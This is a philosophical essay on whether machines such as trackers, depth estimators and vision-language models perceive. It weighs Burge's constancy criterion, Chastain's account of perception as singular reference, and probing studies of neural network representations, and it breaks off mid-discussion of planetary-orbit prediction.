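With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, an angle of 3.7 degrees puts the object about a metre away. (The method stops helping beyond about six metres.) The geometry determines the distance, so the visual system doesn't need to assume anything about what the world is usually like. Yet Burge treats this as a clear case of perception.

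Burge says it is a simple constancy, since a red circle and a blue square at the same distance stimulate the eyes differently but look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't call every stability a constancy. Lightness constancy interests psychologists because the visual system has to separate the effects of surface and lighting on the same quantity of light, and nothing similar happens with distance. If any stability counts, then a drinker who can still taste the juniper in slightly diluted gin also has a constancy, yet Burge classes human smell as mere registration.

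Burge could make a weaker claim about distance. According to Gross, he already accepts that an animal can represent time without a constancy for time, provided it has constancies for something else, and the same may be true of distance. But then a parking sensor that works out distances from echoes wouldn't perceive them, while an animal that did the same sort of calculation would, only because it had constancies for something else.

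### Correcting for distance on the cheap

For machines it matters more whether constancy is sufficient for perception, because constancy is easy to build. A device with a camera and a laser rangefinder could measure a person's visual angle θ and distance d, calculate 2d tan(θ/2), and display 1.8 metres whether the person is 10 or 20 metres away. Burge can decline to count this as perception because the laser supplies the distance, so the input already determines the height. He describes such cases as computation without representation.

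Ganson and colleagues point out that this causes a problem elsewhere. A fruit fly turns to follow movements in the scene around it. Each turn makes the scene seem to move the other way, so a fly that couldn't distinguish its own movements from the world's would keep turning back. It can plausibly tell them apart using the signals that drive its muscles. This direction constancy looks genuine, but here too the inputs determine the result. To keep his claim that constancy is sufficient for perception, Burge has to deny that this one is genuine, and Ganson and colleagues think he does so without a good reason.

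Suppose the gadget loses its laser and works out distance from the position of people's feet instead, as the road camera did. It now goes beyond its input, and the child on the wall will fool it, but it still needs only a couple of lines of trigonometry. If that is enough for perception, then very simple devices can perceive.

Burge can avoid this result. Gross explains that Burge counts a constancy as perceptual only if the mechanism behind it operates on representations. On this view, the salmon has a constancy because it keeps to its course through changing water, but not a perceptual one. But this makes it trivially true that perceptual constancy is sufficient for perception, and nobody can then use constancy alone to settle a disputed case. To know whether the gadget perceives, one would first have to know whether its states represent anything.

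That depends on whether explaining the gadget requires content. Its circuits explain every number it displays, but not why the numbers are usually right on a street and wrong about the child. Any explanation of that has to mention people's heights and the flatness of roads. But a sceptic can say that the numbers are right or wrong only because somebody wants to know how tall people are, which would make their content derived.

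Ganson and colleagues doubt that constancy would help even if the states did have content. They borrow an argument from Dretske about the bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards suitable temperatures because its receptors set off chemical reactions that change its direction. If the environment changed so that the receptors' states indicated something else, the bacterium would go on reacting as before. A rat that has learned to look for treats near white walls would stop looking there if the treats stopped appearing, so what its states indicate affects what it does. A fixed reflex would be like the bacterium's reaction even if the state that triggered it had constancy. A trained network is somewhere in between. It responds as it does because of what its states indicated during training, but once developers freeze its settings, changes in the world no longer alter them.

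Adams and Maher object that Burge puts too much weight on distance from the body. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core is too cold, and it can misfire, but Burge doesn't count it as representation. Adams and Maher see no reason why a state should acquire accuracy conditions just because what it indicates is further away. In their view, an error counts as an inaccuracy only if the system can respond to its errors. Constancy mechanisms regularly undercorrect for distance and can't respond to these errors. Vervet monkeys might meet the condition, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for giving an alarm call when there is no predator.

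This condition seems too strict, because a visual illusion is still a mistake in an animal that could never learn to see through it. But it does distinguish between machines. A clumsy robot that misses a cup and adjusts its next reach would come closer to meeting the condition than a frozen network that judges distances much more accurately.

### Whose state is it?

Burge also requires that a perceptual state belong to the whole individual. The processing happens in a subsystem, but the whole animal sees, and it uses what it sees to eat, find its way, mate and escape. John McDowell argues that the representations in vision science belong only to subsystems and merely enable the individual to perceive. Burge answers that psychologists test their theories against what people report seeing, which would make little sense if the theories weren't about the people.

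The requirement for perception is modest in one respect. Gross reports Burge's example of an animal that can represent only lightness or colour, and perhaps closes its shell in response. However, Burge also holds that sensory states have biological functions. Taken literally, this means that no machine perceives, but it excludes machines by definition rather than by argument. A more plausible requirement is that the sensory state guide coordinated behaviour by the whole animal or machine. A thermostat has hardly any behaviour to coordinate. A car that uses an estimate of a pedestrian's position to brake, steer and replan its route has more behaviour to coordinate than the shelled animal does.

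Burge thinks an animal's needs help determine what its states represent, and the car still has no needs. Perhaps the tasks engineers trained the car to do could play the same role. The case is weaker for a chatbot that describes a photograph, because it isn't in the scene and can't act there.

### Sensing something as outside oneself

A different way to draw the line is to ask whether something senses an object as distinct from itself. Matthen, in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, defends this view and credits plants with a good deal of sensing. If someone lays a potted plant on its side, small bodies sink inside some of its cells and set off a signal, and the stem turns upwards. A pea tendril that someone has rubbed in the dark will coil if it gets light up to two hours later. The Venus flytrap closes when something disturbs its trigger hairs twice in quick succession, and Matthen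 writes this out as a program that goes roughly like this:

1. If the trap is at rest and something touches a hair, switch to alert.
2. If the trap is on alert and something touches a hair, snap shut.
3. If the trap has been on alert for more than about 20 seconds, return to rest.

The program works without representing where the fly is, or even that there is a fly. Roots that grow around a rock seem more like they are exploring, but they can get past it by following pressure or moisture, or by swaying at random until they clear it. So plants respond to things outside them without representing those things as outside.

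Animals that travel to distant targets need more than this. Someone who crosses a crowded room to greet a friend has to locate the friend, the furniture and herself in one space, and correct her course. Matthen thinks that birds and mammals have an innate spatial framework for doing this. His test is therefore stricter than Burge's in one way, since Burge's shelled animal may not represent space at all.

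Matthen concludes that only animals perceive, but his reason isn't specific to animals. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, tracks its own position and plans a route round a chair has something like the framework he describes. His definition of sensing mentions biological functions, so by that definition the robot doesn't even sense, though a plant does. It would be more natural to drop the word "biological" and ask how the robot uses its map.

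### What experience might add

Neither Burge nor Matthen makes experience part of the test. Burge cites blindsight to show that a perceptual state can represent an object without any experience of it. Eilan argues in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* that Burge leaves out part of how seeing gives people access to the world. Suppose someone looks at a table and judges that it is rectangular. A sceptic asks how she knows it has that shape rather than some other property that fits the same pattern of relations, as the weights of the jars fitted the latitudes of the towns. Her natural answer is that she can see the shape itself. A blindsight patient who guesses correctly can't give this answer, because he isn't aware of any shape.

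Eilan argues that on Burge's account the ordinary perceiver can't give it either. If the table merely causes her experience, the experience could be the same whichever of the properties had caused it. Eilan therefore prefers a relational view, on which the table and its shape are constituents of the experience, not causes of it. Burge could reply that evolution has attuned our senses to the properties that nature contains. Eilan grants that this would answer the sceptic, but it would do so equally well for the blindsight patient. We think ordinary perceivers are much better placed than that patient.

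This is a good reason to think that experience contributes to knowledge, but a weak one for thinking that states without experience can't be accurate or inaccurate. Eilan allows that Burge's causal account may be right about blindsight. If so, it could also be right about a car, which would then represent the pedestrian without her being present to it as she is to someone who sees her.

### A thermostat, a camera and a depth estimator

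A thermostat can't distinguish the warmth of the room from the warmth of a candle under its strip. It has no perceptual constancy, so on Burge's account it only registers information.

A camera with automatic white balance comes closer to perceiving. The light from a sheet of paper depends on the lamp as well as the paper, and a simple way to correct for the lamp is to assume that the colours in a scene average out to grey. Suppose that under a yellowish lamp the paper gives red, green and blue readings of 200, 160 and 100, while the whole scene averages 150, 120 and 75. If the camera multiplies red readings by 0.8 and blue readings by 1.6, the average becomes grey and the paper's readings become 160, 160 and 160, which is neutral. In daylight the multipliers are different, but the paper still comes out neutral. If an orange wall fills the picture, the assumption is false and the camera turns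 the wall grey.

So the camera has a constancy, an assumption and even an illusion. But it adjusts the whole picture for people to look at. It doesn't pick out the paper from the rest of the scene, and nothing it does depends on the paper's colour. Its method may also differ from the human one. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) cites evidence that people are good at keeping track of surface colours and poor at judging the colour of the light. For Burge, the important question about the method is whether it operates on representations, and multiplying colour readings doesn't seem to require any.

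A more serious candidate is a network that takes a single photograph and estimates the distance to each point in it. The photograph alone doesn't determine those distances, so the network relies on what it learned in training, such as how roads recede and how big cars usually are. It can therefore be wrong, for example about a life-size poster. Suppose the network lets a car attribute the same height to a pedestrian as she gets closer, and the car brakes in time partly because of this. It is then natural to explain the braking by saying that the car represented her position correctly. On Burge's account, the main remaining doubt is whether a car is the right kind of individual.

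### Testing vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images as well as text, so researchers can ask them about size, shape and colour. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested 155 such models. The paper's introduction describes 253 experiments, although the abstract says 236. The materials included 223 photographs or videos, 25 items from classic psychology experiments and 5 AI-generated images of geometric shapes. The models were given no worked examples.

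On average they were right 72 per cent of the time about shape, 59 per cent about colour and 58 per cent about size. The weakest scored below 20 per cent overall, and the best, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 percentage points higher on average, though the number of parameters explained only 28 per cent of the variation in scores.

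Sun and colleagues ask whether the models are responding to what stays the same in the world, or whether their success is a by-product of their training data. This is hard to tell from answers alone. For example, a round plate seen at an angle appears as an ellipse in the picture, but a model might output "round" just because plates are usually round.

Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, show how far such background knowledge can go. They asked models for the sizes of ordinary objects in photographs and compared the answers with 331 tape measurements. ChatGPT 5.5, given the questions without the photographs, came within 10 per cent of the right size 37 per cent of the time. The best open-weight models, given the photographs, did so 31 per cent of the time, and a person who saw the photographs did so 39 per cent of the time. On a larger set of photographs of nine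 kinds of object, the two largest open-weight models beat ChatGPT. But the models made little use of the geometry of the scene, which a system with size constancy would be expected to use.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used plain cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in various sizes, so that models could not rely on familiar objects. The models had to judge statements about the scene, and for half of the statements a cue in the flat picture pointed to the wrong answer. In one scene, a cube was 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects was only 60, but the gap was further away and wide enough for the cube. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all got this wrong, but all got it right when Dan gave them a map of the scene from above.

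At low reasoning effort, the three models were right on 76 to 86 per cent of all the statements. They were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue pointed the right way than when it didn't. Some of this gap might have other causes, such as one object hiding the place where two others touched. Without the two kinds of statement most affected, the gap was 7 to 29 points.

Dan also asked the models to draw the scene from above, and scored the drawings on a scale where 0 meant copying the picture's layout and 1 meant showing the true layout. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 on medium scenes and 0.12 on hard ones, while Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6 on both, which is close to what people achieve in real scenes. Human constancy is also incomplete, so an imperfect score doesn't show that a model only copies the picture.

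A wrong answer also does not show that a model has no information about depth. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that many models use height in the image as a shortcut for distance. But *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) recovered the correct depth order from models' internal states even when their answers were wrong, and corrected some answers by strengthening that signal. A model may therefore contain a state that tracks real depth while its answer depends on something else.

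If a model passed Dan's test completely, knowledge of plates and microwaves couldn't explain the result, and we would have good evidence that the model recovers the layout of the scene from the picture. But it might do this with something like the gadget's trigonometry, and as Gross points out, one can't tell from a constancy alone whether it is perceptual. Passing also wouldn't show that the model experienced the cube, or that any of its states picked out that particular cube, as Burge thinks a perception must.

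### Smith's registration

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used "registration" for something much more demanding than Burge's information registration. To register the world in Smith's sense is to take it to consist of objects that have properties and stand in relations. The world can often be registered in more than one way. A stretch of rocky coast might have five islands or twelve, depending on the tide and on how big a rock has to be to count, so someone who says there are five has registered the coast in one of several possible ways.

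In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith denied that the AI systems of the time registered the world in this sense. He thought deep learning was an advance because it could work with fine detail, whereas older programs started from ready-made categories. But he held that taking something to be an object requires distinguishing it from one's own representation of it, and being willing to give up the representation if the object doesn't match it. It also requires caring whether the representation is right, a condition he took from Haugeland. He called what the systems did "reckoning" and contrasted it with judgment.

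Constancy tests don't measure this. Suppose a woman walks behind a parked van and doesn't come out. A pedestrian tracker may delete her track after a few seconds. A person would assume that she was still there or had left unseen, because people don't stop existing when they are out of sight. A robot that drove round the van, found her and corrected its map would do part of what Smith asked for. It is much harder to say what would show that the robot cared whether its map was right.

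## Perceiving as successfully referring

A robot that drives round a van to look for a particular woman needs a state that is about her, not just the information that somebody is there, because it should keep looking if it finds someone else. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness singular reference. In *Reference and Context* (1975), Charles Chastain proposed that perception is a kind of singular reference. On his view, a person perceives a thing if and only if she has a sense experience that refers to it.

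### Seeing the moon

When someone says "The cat died", the words "the cat" refer to a particular cat. Chastain thought that parts of maps, pictures and experiences refer in a similar way. A blue line on a map can refer to the Mississippi, and the sensation of a white disk on a dark background can refer to the moon. Someone looking at the night sky sees the moon because the white-disk part of her experience refers to it.

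A person's perception of the moon refers to the moon because information passes from the moon to her along a causal path, not because the moon matches her experience. Suppose that special lenses make a dark disk on white paper look like a white disk on a dark background. Chastain says that the person wearing them sees the dark disk. Even if exactly one white disk on a dark background exists elsewhere in the world and fits her experience perfectly, she doesn't see that one.

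The handout *external particulars* (2009) reports a similar case from the philosopher Michael Tye. A yellow cube stands behind a mirror, and the mirror reflects a white cube that looks yellow in the lighting. There is a yellow cube where the viewer seems to see one, but she is seeing the white cube and gets its colour wrong. If her experience represented only that there is a yellow cube in that place, it would be accurate. So the case suggests that her experience is also about a particular cube.

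Chastain said that his criterion could define "perceive" for people who already understood "refer", or "refer" for people who already understood "perceive". Either way, it requires a certain sort of causal connection between the thing and the experience, and he admitted that nobody could yet say what sort. Until someone can, the criterion is little help with machines. Explaining perception in terms of reference may also be risky. In *Perceptual Particularity*, Schellenberg (2016) holds that perception grounds demonstrative reference, the kind people make with "this" and "that". Chastain also thought that perception is usually what connects words with things, so he couldn't explain how experiences refer by saying that they borrow their reference from words.

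### Referring to Banquo

McLaughlin (1989) rejects the proposal in *Why Perception is not Singular Reference*. According to the chapter's abstract, much depends on the proposal because Chastain thought that chains of reference mostly begin with perception. The abstract doesn't give the argument against it. One obvious difficulty is that an experience might refer to something the person doesn't perceive.

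Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, and later he hallucinates Banquo, his murdered comrade. *Hallucinating real things* (James 2014) argues that the first hallucination is of no particular dagger, but that the second is of Banquo himself. If so, Macbeth has a visual experience that refers to Banquo, and Chastain's criterion wrongly implies that he perceives Banquo.

Chastain can reply by appealing to his view that a memory of a house refers to that house because an earlier experience did. James classes hallucinations like Macbeth's as an unusual kind of remembering, so Macbeth's experience also seems to get its reference from earlier ones. The criterion could require that an experience refer to a thing through the senses now, not just through memory. This amendment is reasonable, but it gives up the simple idea that an experience that refers to something is thereby a perception of it.

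The amendment matters even more if Byrne and Manzotti (2022) are right, in *Hallucination and Its Objects*, that every hallucination has a physical object, though its parts may be scattered across space and time. Having an object then couldn't distinguish perceiving from hallucinating. The difference would have to lie in how the object and the experience are connected.

### A link, the right link and a correct feature

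Successful perception might require a causal link of the right kind to the object, and perhaps at least one correct attribution.

An ordinary hallucination has no referent. If a feverish man seems to see a rat on his blanket and no rat helped cause the experience, Chastain's answer to "What did he see?" is "Nothing". A pedestrian tracker can fail in a similar way by drawing a box round a patch of camera noise. If it draws a box round a life-size figure on an advertisement, there is something for the box to refer to, and the mistake is labelling it a person.

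A deviant cause is harder to rule out. Suppose a surgeon looks at an apple on her desk and stimulates a patient's visual cortex so that he seems to see an apple just like it. The apple helped to cause his experience, and information about its colour and shape reached him, but he doesn't see it. Perhaps this is because his experience depends too much on the surgeon's decisions. If a machine replaced her and updated the stimulation as the apple rolled about, the machine would start to look like an artificial eye, and it's hard to say exactly where seeing would begin.

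Cars raise the same problem. If an engineer watching a monitor types a pedestrian's position into the car's list of tracks, the new entry may well be about her. But the car hasn't perceived her; it is more as if someone had told it she was there.

The third requirement concerns objects that look wrong in every way. The disk behind the lenses at least looked round, but Chastain quotes a harder case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. People sometimes complain of specks floating in front of them, and a doctor may explain that they are seeing debris in the fluid of the eye. Anscombe accepted that they see the debris, even though it isn't where they say it is. But she thought that if the debris made someone see a little red devil, nobody would say he saw the debris.

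Chastain himself relied on information more than on correct features. Before a migraine, some people see a bright zigzag arc that takes about 20 minutes to spread across their visual field. According to one theory, a wave of electrical activity moving across the visual cortex causes the arc, and its shape and speed reflect how the neurons are arranged. Chastain concluded that these people visually perceive events in their own cortex, though he was inclined to deny that they literally see them. This seems too generous, because a rash can carry information about a virus without being a perception of it.

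### Which fly?

Burge distinguishes singular elements of a perception, which pick out particular things, from attributive elements, which characterise them. In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green describe perception, on his view, as structured like the phrase "that F", as in "that round thing". The perception is accurate if "that" picks out something and the thing it picks out is F. In an ordinary hallucination, the singular element picks out nothing. In the lens case, it picks out the disk, but the attributive element wrongly characterises the disk as white.

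For Burge, attributives also guide reference. The visual system uses features such as an object's shape and place to single it out. It can be wrong about some of these and still refer to the object, but Burge thinks that to refer to a body, it must get some very general fact about the body's shape right, for example that it is bounded or holds together. On this view, a self-driving car that mistakes a dustbin for a child could still be referring to the dustbin. If it drew a box round a shadow and two unconnected bits of wall, it might not be referring to any body.

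In a *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz questions whether perception always needs singular elements. Suppose a frog sees a fly, and someone secretly replaces it with another that looks just like it. The content of the frog's perception changes if it is *that fly is passing*, but not if it is *some fly is passing*. Schwarz thinks there are good reasons to prefer the second answer, and complains that Burge just stipulates the first.

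Schwarz has a point about the frog, because either fly would serve equally well as food. A father watching his daughter in a playground is different. If another child in the same coat took her place, he would go on watching contentedly, but only because he had mistaken that child for his daughter. We can't explain his behaviour well without saying which child he is looking out for.

### Fingers on moving dots

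Zenon Pylyshyn thought that vision can refer to things without describing them. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001), he compares this kind of reference to the word "that". We can think "that is red" about something without first deciding what it is. To see that six dots form a line, the visual system has to pick out those six, even if they all look alike and are changing colour.

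Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has four or five indexes, which work like fingers resting on moving objects. An object causes an index to attach to it, and the index stays attached as the object moves and changes. The rest of the mind can use the index to find out the object's colour or to direct a hand towards it.

He also noted that a purely causal link doesn't allow for misperception. One can misperceive a thing only by perceiving it as something it isn't, and an index doesn't represent its object as anything. An index could therefore provide reference without attribution, but by itself it wouldn't be a representation in the sense of having accuracy conditions.

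Echeverri (2017), in *Visual Reference and Iconic Content*, disagrees, arguing that the visual system refers to an object by building something like a picture of it out of edges, corners and patches of colour. The system combines these using principles such as that objects hold together and move along continuous paths. The picture can be wrong before the system attributes any further property to the object. In a cluttered room, for example, the system might treat parts of two touching boxes as one object. Picking out an object is therefore something the system can fail at. This seems true of machines too, since an object detector may draw a single box round two people who are hugging.

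The main evidence for indexes comes from multiple-object tracking. In a typical experiment, a volunteer looks at a screen with eight identical dots, four of which flash. Then all eight move unpredictably for several seconds, and the volunteer has to say which ones flashed. People can usually follow about four. In 1988 Pylyshyn and Ron Storm compared volunteers with a computer model that moved its attention from one dot to the next and updated a stored record of each dot's location. The volunteers were right 87 per cent of the time and the model only about 30 per cent. Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people track the dots in parallel, without having to encode their locations.

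Later evidence counts against a fixed set of indexes. People can follow eight dots with 94 per cent accuracy if the dots move slowly enough. They also lose track of which target is which. In an experiment by Pylyshyn, discussed in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024), each target had a label at the start. After ten seconds, people picked out the targets with 70 per cent accuracy but labelled them correctly only 30 per cent of the time. Someone who followed four targets perfectly but guessed their labels would get 25 per cent right on average. If an index stayed on each target throughout, it's hard to see why people would confuse the labels so often.

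In two experiments, Ayare and Srivastava found that people identified targets about as well as they tracked them when there were up to three, but did worse at identifying them when there were more. They also built a model that tracks without indexes. It has one map of where objects are and another of where attention is. When an object leaves an attended place, attention shifts to a nearby place that has one. The model never records which target is which, yet it reproduces several patterns in human performance, including the gap between tracking and labelling.

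This is evidence that people could track dots without indexes, but it doesn't prove that they do. A defender of indexes could say that the indexes stay on the targets and people just forget the labels. But the model shows that a system can keep its attention on the right things without a separate pointer to each of them. So a machine's success at following four pedestrians doesn't show that it has four states, each about a different person.

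### A cherry in the bowl

Barkasi and Openshaw (2024), in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, challenge the other half of Chastain's criterion, that perceiving a thing requires an experience that refers to it. Their first case is seeing a medium-sized group of nearby objects, such as a bowl of thirty cherries. Someone who glances at the bowl seems to see the cherries, but her visual system may represent the group without representing each cherry separately. Their second case is hearing an object when the brain has bound its sound to the wrong thing. This might happen with a ventriloquist, whom the audience still hears even if their brains assign the voice to the dummy.

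Barkasi and Openshaw conclude that experiencing an object requires only that sensory information reveal it. They consider this common and robust, but think that representing an object is demanding and fragile.

Chastain could reply that part of an experience can refer to a group, just as "the soldiers" can refer to several men. That would explain how someone sees the cherries together, but not whether she sees the small one at the back. If removing it would not change her experience, it is natural to doubt that she sees it. The ventriloquist is a better counterexample, because the audience certainly hears him. But one could also say that they hear a voice, which their brains do represent, and are wrong about where it comes from.

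Even if Barkasi and Openshaw are right, perceiving isn't easy for a machine. In their cases, a person experiences an object that her brain doesn't represent. A machine without experience that also didn't represent the object would have only sensory information, as a thermostat does.

### Who is number 7?

A motion detector above a garage door is causally linked to whatever sets it off. A common type compares the heat reaching two halves of a sensor and turns on a light when the difference changes quickly. A particular cat may set it off one night, but a fox or two burglars would put it in the same state. The detector has no state that is about that cat in particular. If its state represents anything, the content is at most *something warm is moving*.

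A pedestrian tracker comes closer to referring because it gives each person a separate label. Suppose it has labelled Maya 7 and Tom 9. Maya walks behind a parked van from the left and Tom from the right, and they pass each other out of sight. Tom comes out on the left, close to where Maya disappeared, and the tracker labels him 7.

If label 7 works like one of Pylyshyn's indexes, it now picks out Tom, because the label is causally attached to him. The label itself isn't mistaken. But the program may have stored the information that 7 has a red coat, and if Tom's coat is blue, that information is false of him.

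Burge's account suggests instead that the new box refers to Tom and correctly represents him as a person, and that the tracker's error is to treat him as the person who went behind the van from the left. Quilty-Dunn and Green would call this a failure to maintain reference, which they distinguish from locking on to something in the first place. The tracker locked on to Tom when he came out, but it didn't maintain its reference to Maya.

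They also argue that the features people use to maintain reference vary with the situation. A tracker could benefit from the same flexibility. Here it relied on position, but the colour of the coats would have distinguished Maya from Tom. If both coats had been red, it could have predicted that each person would keep walking in the same direction, but that would have failed if Maya and Tom had met behind the van and turned back.

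On Chastain's account, label 7 has two ancestries. The boxes from before the van lead back to Maya, and the latest one leads to Tom. In Chastain's example, a man sees someone enter City Hall and a minute later sees that person's identical twin come out. He later thinks of "the man I saw at City Hall", giving equal weight to both memories. Chastain asked whether the phrase refers to both twins or to neither, and left the question open. He refused to say that it refers to whichever twin makes more of the man's beliefs true, because he saw no reason to assume that people usually manage to refer to something despite their mistakes.

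The right answer depends on what the tracker does with the label. If a car brakes for anyone in its path and ignores the labels, the new box can be about Tom without 7 being about anyone. The swap is then like replacing Fred with another fly. But suppose a robot carrying Maya's shopping follows whoever has label 7 and ends up in Tom's kitchen. The best explanation is that the robot was keeping track of Maya and mistook Tom for her, so it makes sense to say that 7 still refers to her.

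Teleosemantics supports this description if training selected the label because it stayed with one person. But if the robot spends the next month with Tom and learns his walk, his voice and his address, nearly everything it has stored under 7 will come from him. By then it seems better to say that 7 refers to Tom. In between, there may be no fact about whom it refers to.

### Taking out the experience

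If we replace "sense experience" with "internal state" in Chastain's criterion, a system perceives a thing if and only if it has an internal state that refers to it. This can't be right as it stands, because Ava's belief about Lionel Jospin is an internal state that refers to him, and she has never seen him. The modified criterion is instead a condition for representing a particular thing, whether or not the system perceives it.

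The words "sense experience" excluded beliefs, but they also brought in consciousness. One can exclude beliefs without mentioning consciousness by requiring that the state currently refer to the thing through the system's senses. Chastain's theory can accommodate this change fairly easily, because he was a materialist who thought that states with content could be unconscious, and he counted photographs among the things whose parts can refer. When a satellite photographs a hurricane and transmits the picture to a television, part of the image refers to the hurricane without anyone having to describe it.

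However, the satellite picture might refer to the hurricane only because people use it to learn about the hurricane, just as a line on a map refers to a river. Chastain said he had no materialist account of what gives an experience its content. He meant his criterion to identify which thing an experience is about, given that it has content. If we apply it to a tracker, we need another reason to think the tracker's states have content of their own, such as their role in training.

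Suppose they do, and one of them refers to Tom through the camera. Burge could count this as perception if the tracker met his other conditions, including constancy, since he doesn't require experience. Eilan's relational view is about experience, so it doesn't apply to a tracker that has none.

In people, referring to a thing through the senses and being aware of it usually occur together, so we seldom need to distinguish them when we use the word "see", except perhaps in cases of blindsight. "The car sees Tom" could therefore be true if seeing is sensory reference and false if seeing requires awareness.

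### When the object is gone

While Maya is behind the van, no light from her reaches the camera. The tracker's prediction of where she is can still be about her, because it comes from earlier frames in which the camera recorded her. Similarly, Schwarz describes a jumping spider that takes a roundabout route to its prey and often loses sight of it on the way. He thinks the spider still represents where the prey is, though it can hardly be perceiving the prey at those moments.

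Such a state can't succeed merely by matching something in the world. Chastain imagined remembering his childhood home as a white house with a green roof. Even if the roof was really brown, and a house he never saw was white with a green roof, his memory would still be of his own house. By the same reasoning, if a robot learned last week where its charger was and someone has since moved it two metres, the robot's state is wrong about that charger, even if another charger is now in the old place.

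This suggests that a learned state refers to a particular thing only if it came from earlier contact with that thing and the system still uses it in dealing with that thing. Whether the state is accurate is a separate question. If the robot drives to the wrong spot, searches nearby and updates its map when it finds the charger, its behaviour supports the view that the state was about that charger all along. But if the robot would plug into any charger it came across, the state might only be about where to find power.

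When a state comes from many encounters, it is less clear what the state refers to. In *Remembering Objects*, Openshaw (2022) discusses a distinction between episodic memory, which can record an event after a single exposure, and more general memories that combine information from several occasions. A network that has learned from thousands of photographs of one dog could have a state about that dog. If each photograph showed a different dog, the state would have causal links with thousands of animals but single out none of them. It might still represent dogs in general, and succeed when it helps the network recognise an unfamiliar dog.

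## Representations learned inside neural networks

A network's outputs alone rarely settle what its states are about, so researchers also examine its activations. They train a small model, called a probe, to read some property from these activations. They can then change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents which words are nouns. They run many sentences through it and record the activations for each word at one layer. Then they train a probe, usually a very simple model, to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe, for example, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists probes among the most widely used tools for studying what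 networks represent.

If a probe predicts a property well, researchers usually conclude that the model "has learned information relevant for the property" (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a stronger assumption behind some of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. But predictability isn't enough for representation, since one can also predict a tree's age from its rings, which don't represent anything.

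Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria instead. A pattern of activations represents a property of the model's inputs if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property,
2. the model uses that information to perform its task, and
3. the pattern could misrepresent the property.

A successful probe establishes only the first, by setting a minimum for the amount of information in the activations:

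I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Here Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property without seeing the activations, and L is the probe's average loss. For example, if a square in a board game is equally likely to be black, white or empty, H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 1.38 bits of information about the square.

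A successful probe can still mislead, because a powerful probe might compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. The list of moves in a game determines where every piece is, so a large enough probe could compute the board position from the moves alone. Harding therefore considers only simple probes whose computations resemble those the network's later layers could perform.

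Researchers would test whether the model uses the information by altering its activations until all probes for the property became less certain about it, while probes for other properties gave the same results as before. If the model then did worse at its task, it had been using the information. The other properties need to stay fixed because changing them could also make the model do worse. Harding imagines a model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". An intervention meant to remove information about which nouns are singular might also scramble the information about which noun is the subject, and the model would then fail for that reason instead.

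Researchers can test for misrepresentation by changing a model's activations to encode the correct information and checking whether its error disappears. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. She shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, and changes nothing else. If the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical, she has good evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

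*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so saying that a system represents something explains less. It also drops the third criterion. Researchers don't have to observe a state in error to identify it as a representation, but the state must still be capable of error to count as one.

### A board made of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The network learned to output mostly legal moves. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

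Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change the colour that a probe would read for a square, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the network used the information. It also gives some sense to the idea of error, because the altered state was wrong about the game so far and led the network to predict moves that were illegal in the actual game. David Chalmers discusses such edits in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using the example of a pattern that corresponds to a black tile on e4.

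The network's activations, though, represent at most the position that the moves lead to, not a particular board. They would be the same whether two people had played the game in a café or a computer had generated the moves at random.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board position when they learn a new task. They gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small number of examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. On a second measure, which was higher when a network gave different labels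 to different boards, the network trained on Othello scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84.

One explanation is that the networks grouped together boards with the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

These results don't refute Li and colleagues, because a network might have information about every square but rely mainly on whatever determines which moves are legal. Further training also changes a network, so poor performance afterwards doesn't show that the state was missing before. But the results suggest that the network's use of the board was tied to predicting moves. If so, Harding was right to make representation relative to a task, at least for this network.

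### Ellipses or forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets' positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Johannes Kepler could already predict orbits very well in the seventeenth century by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

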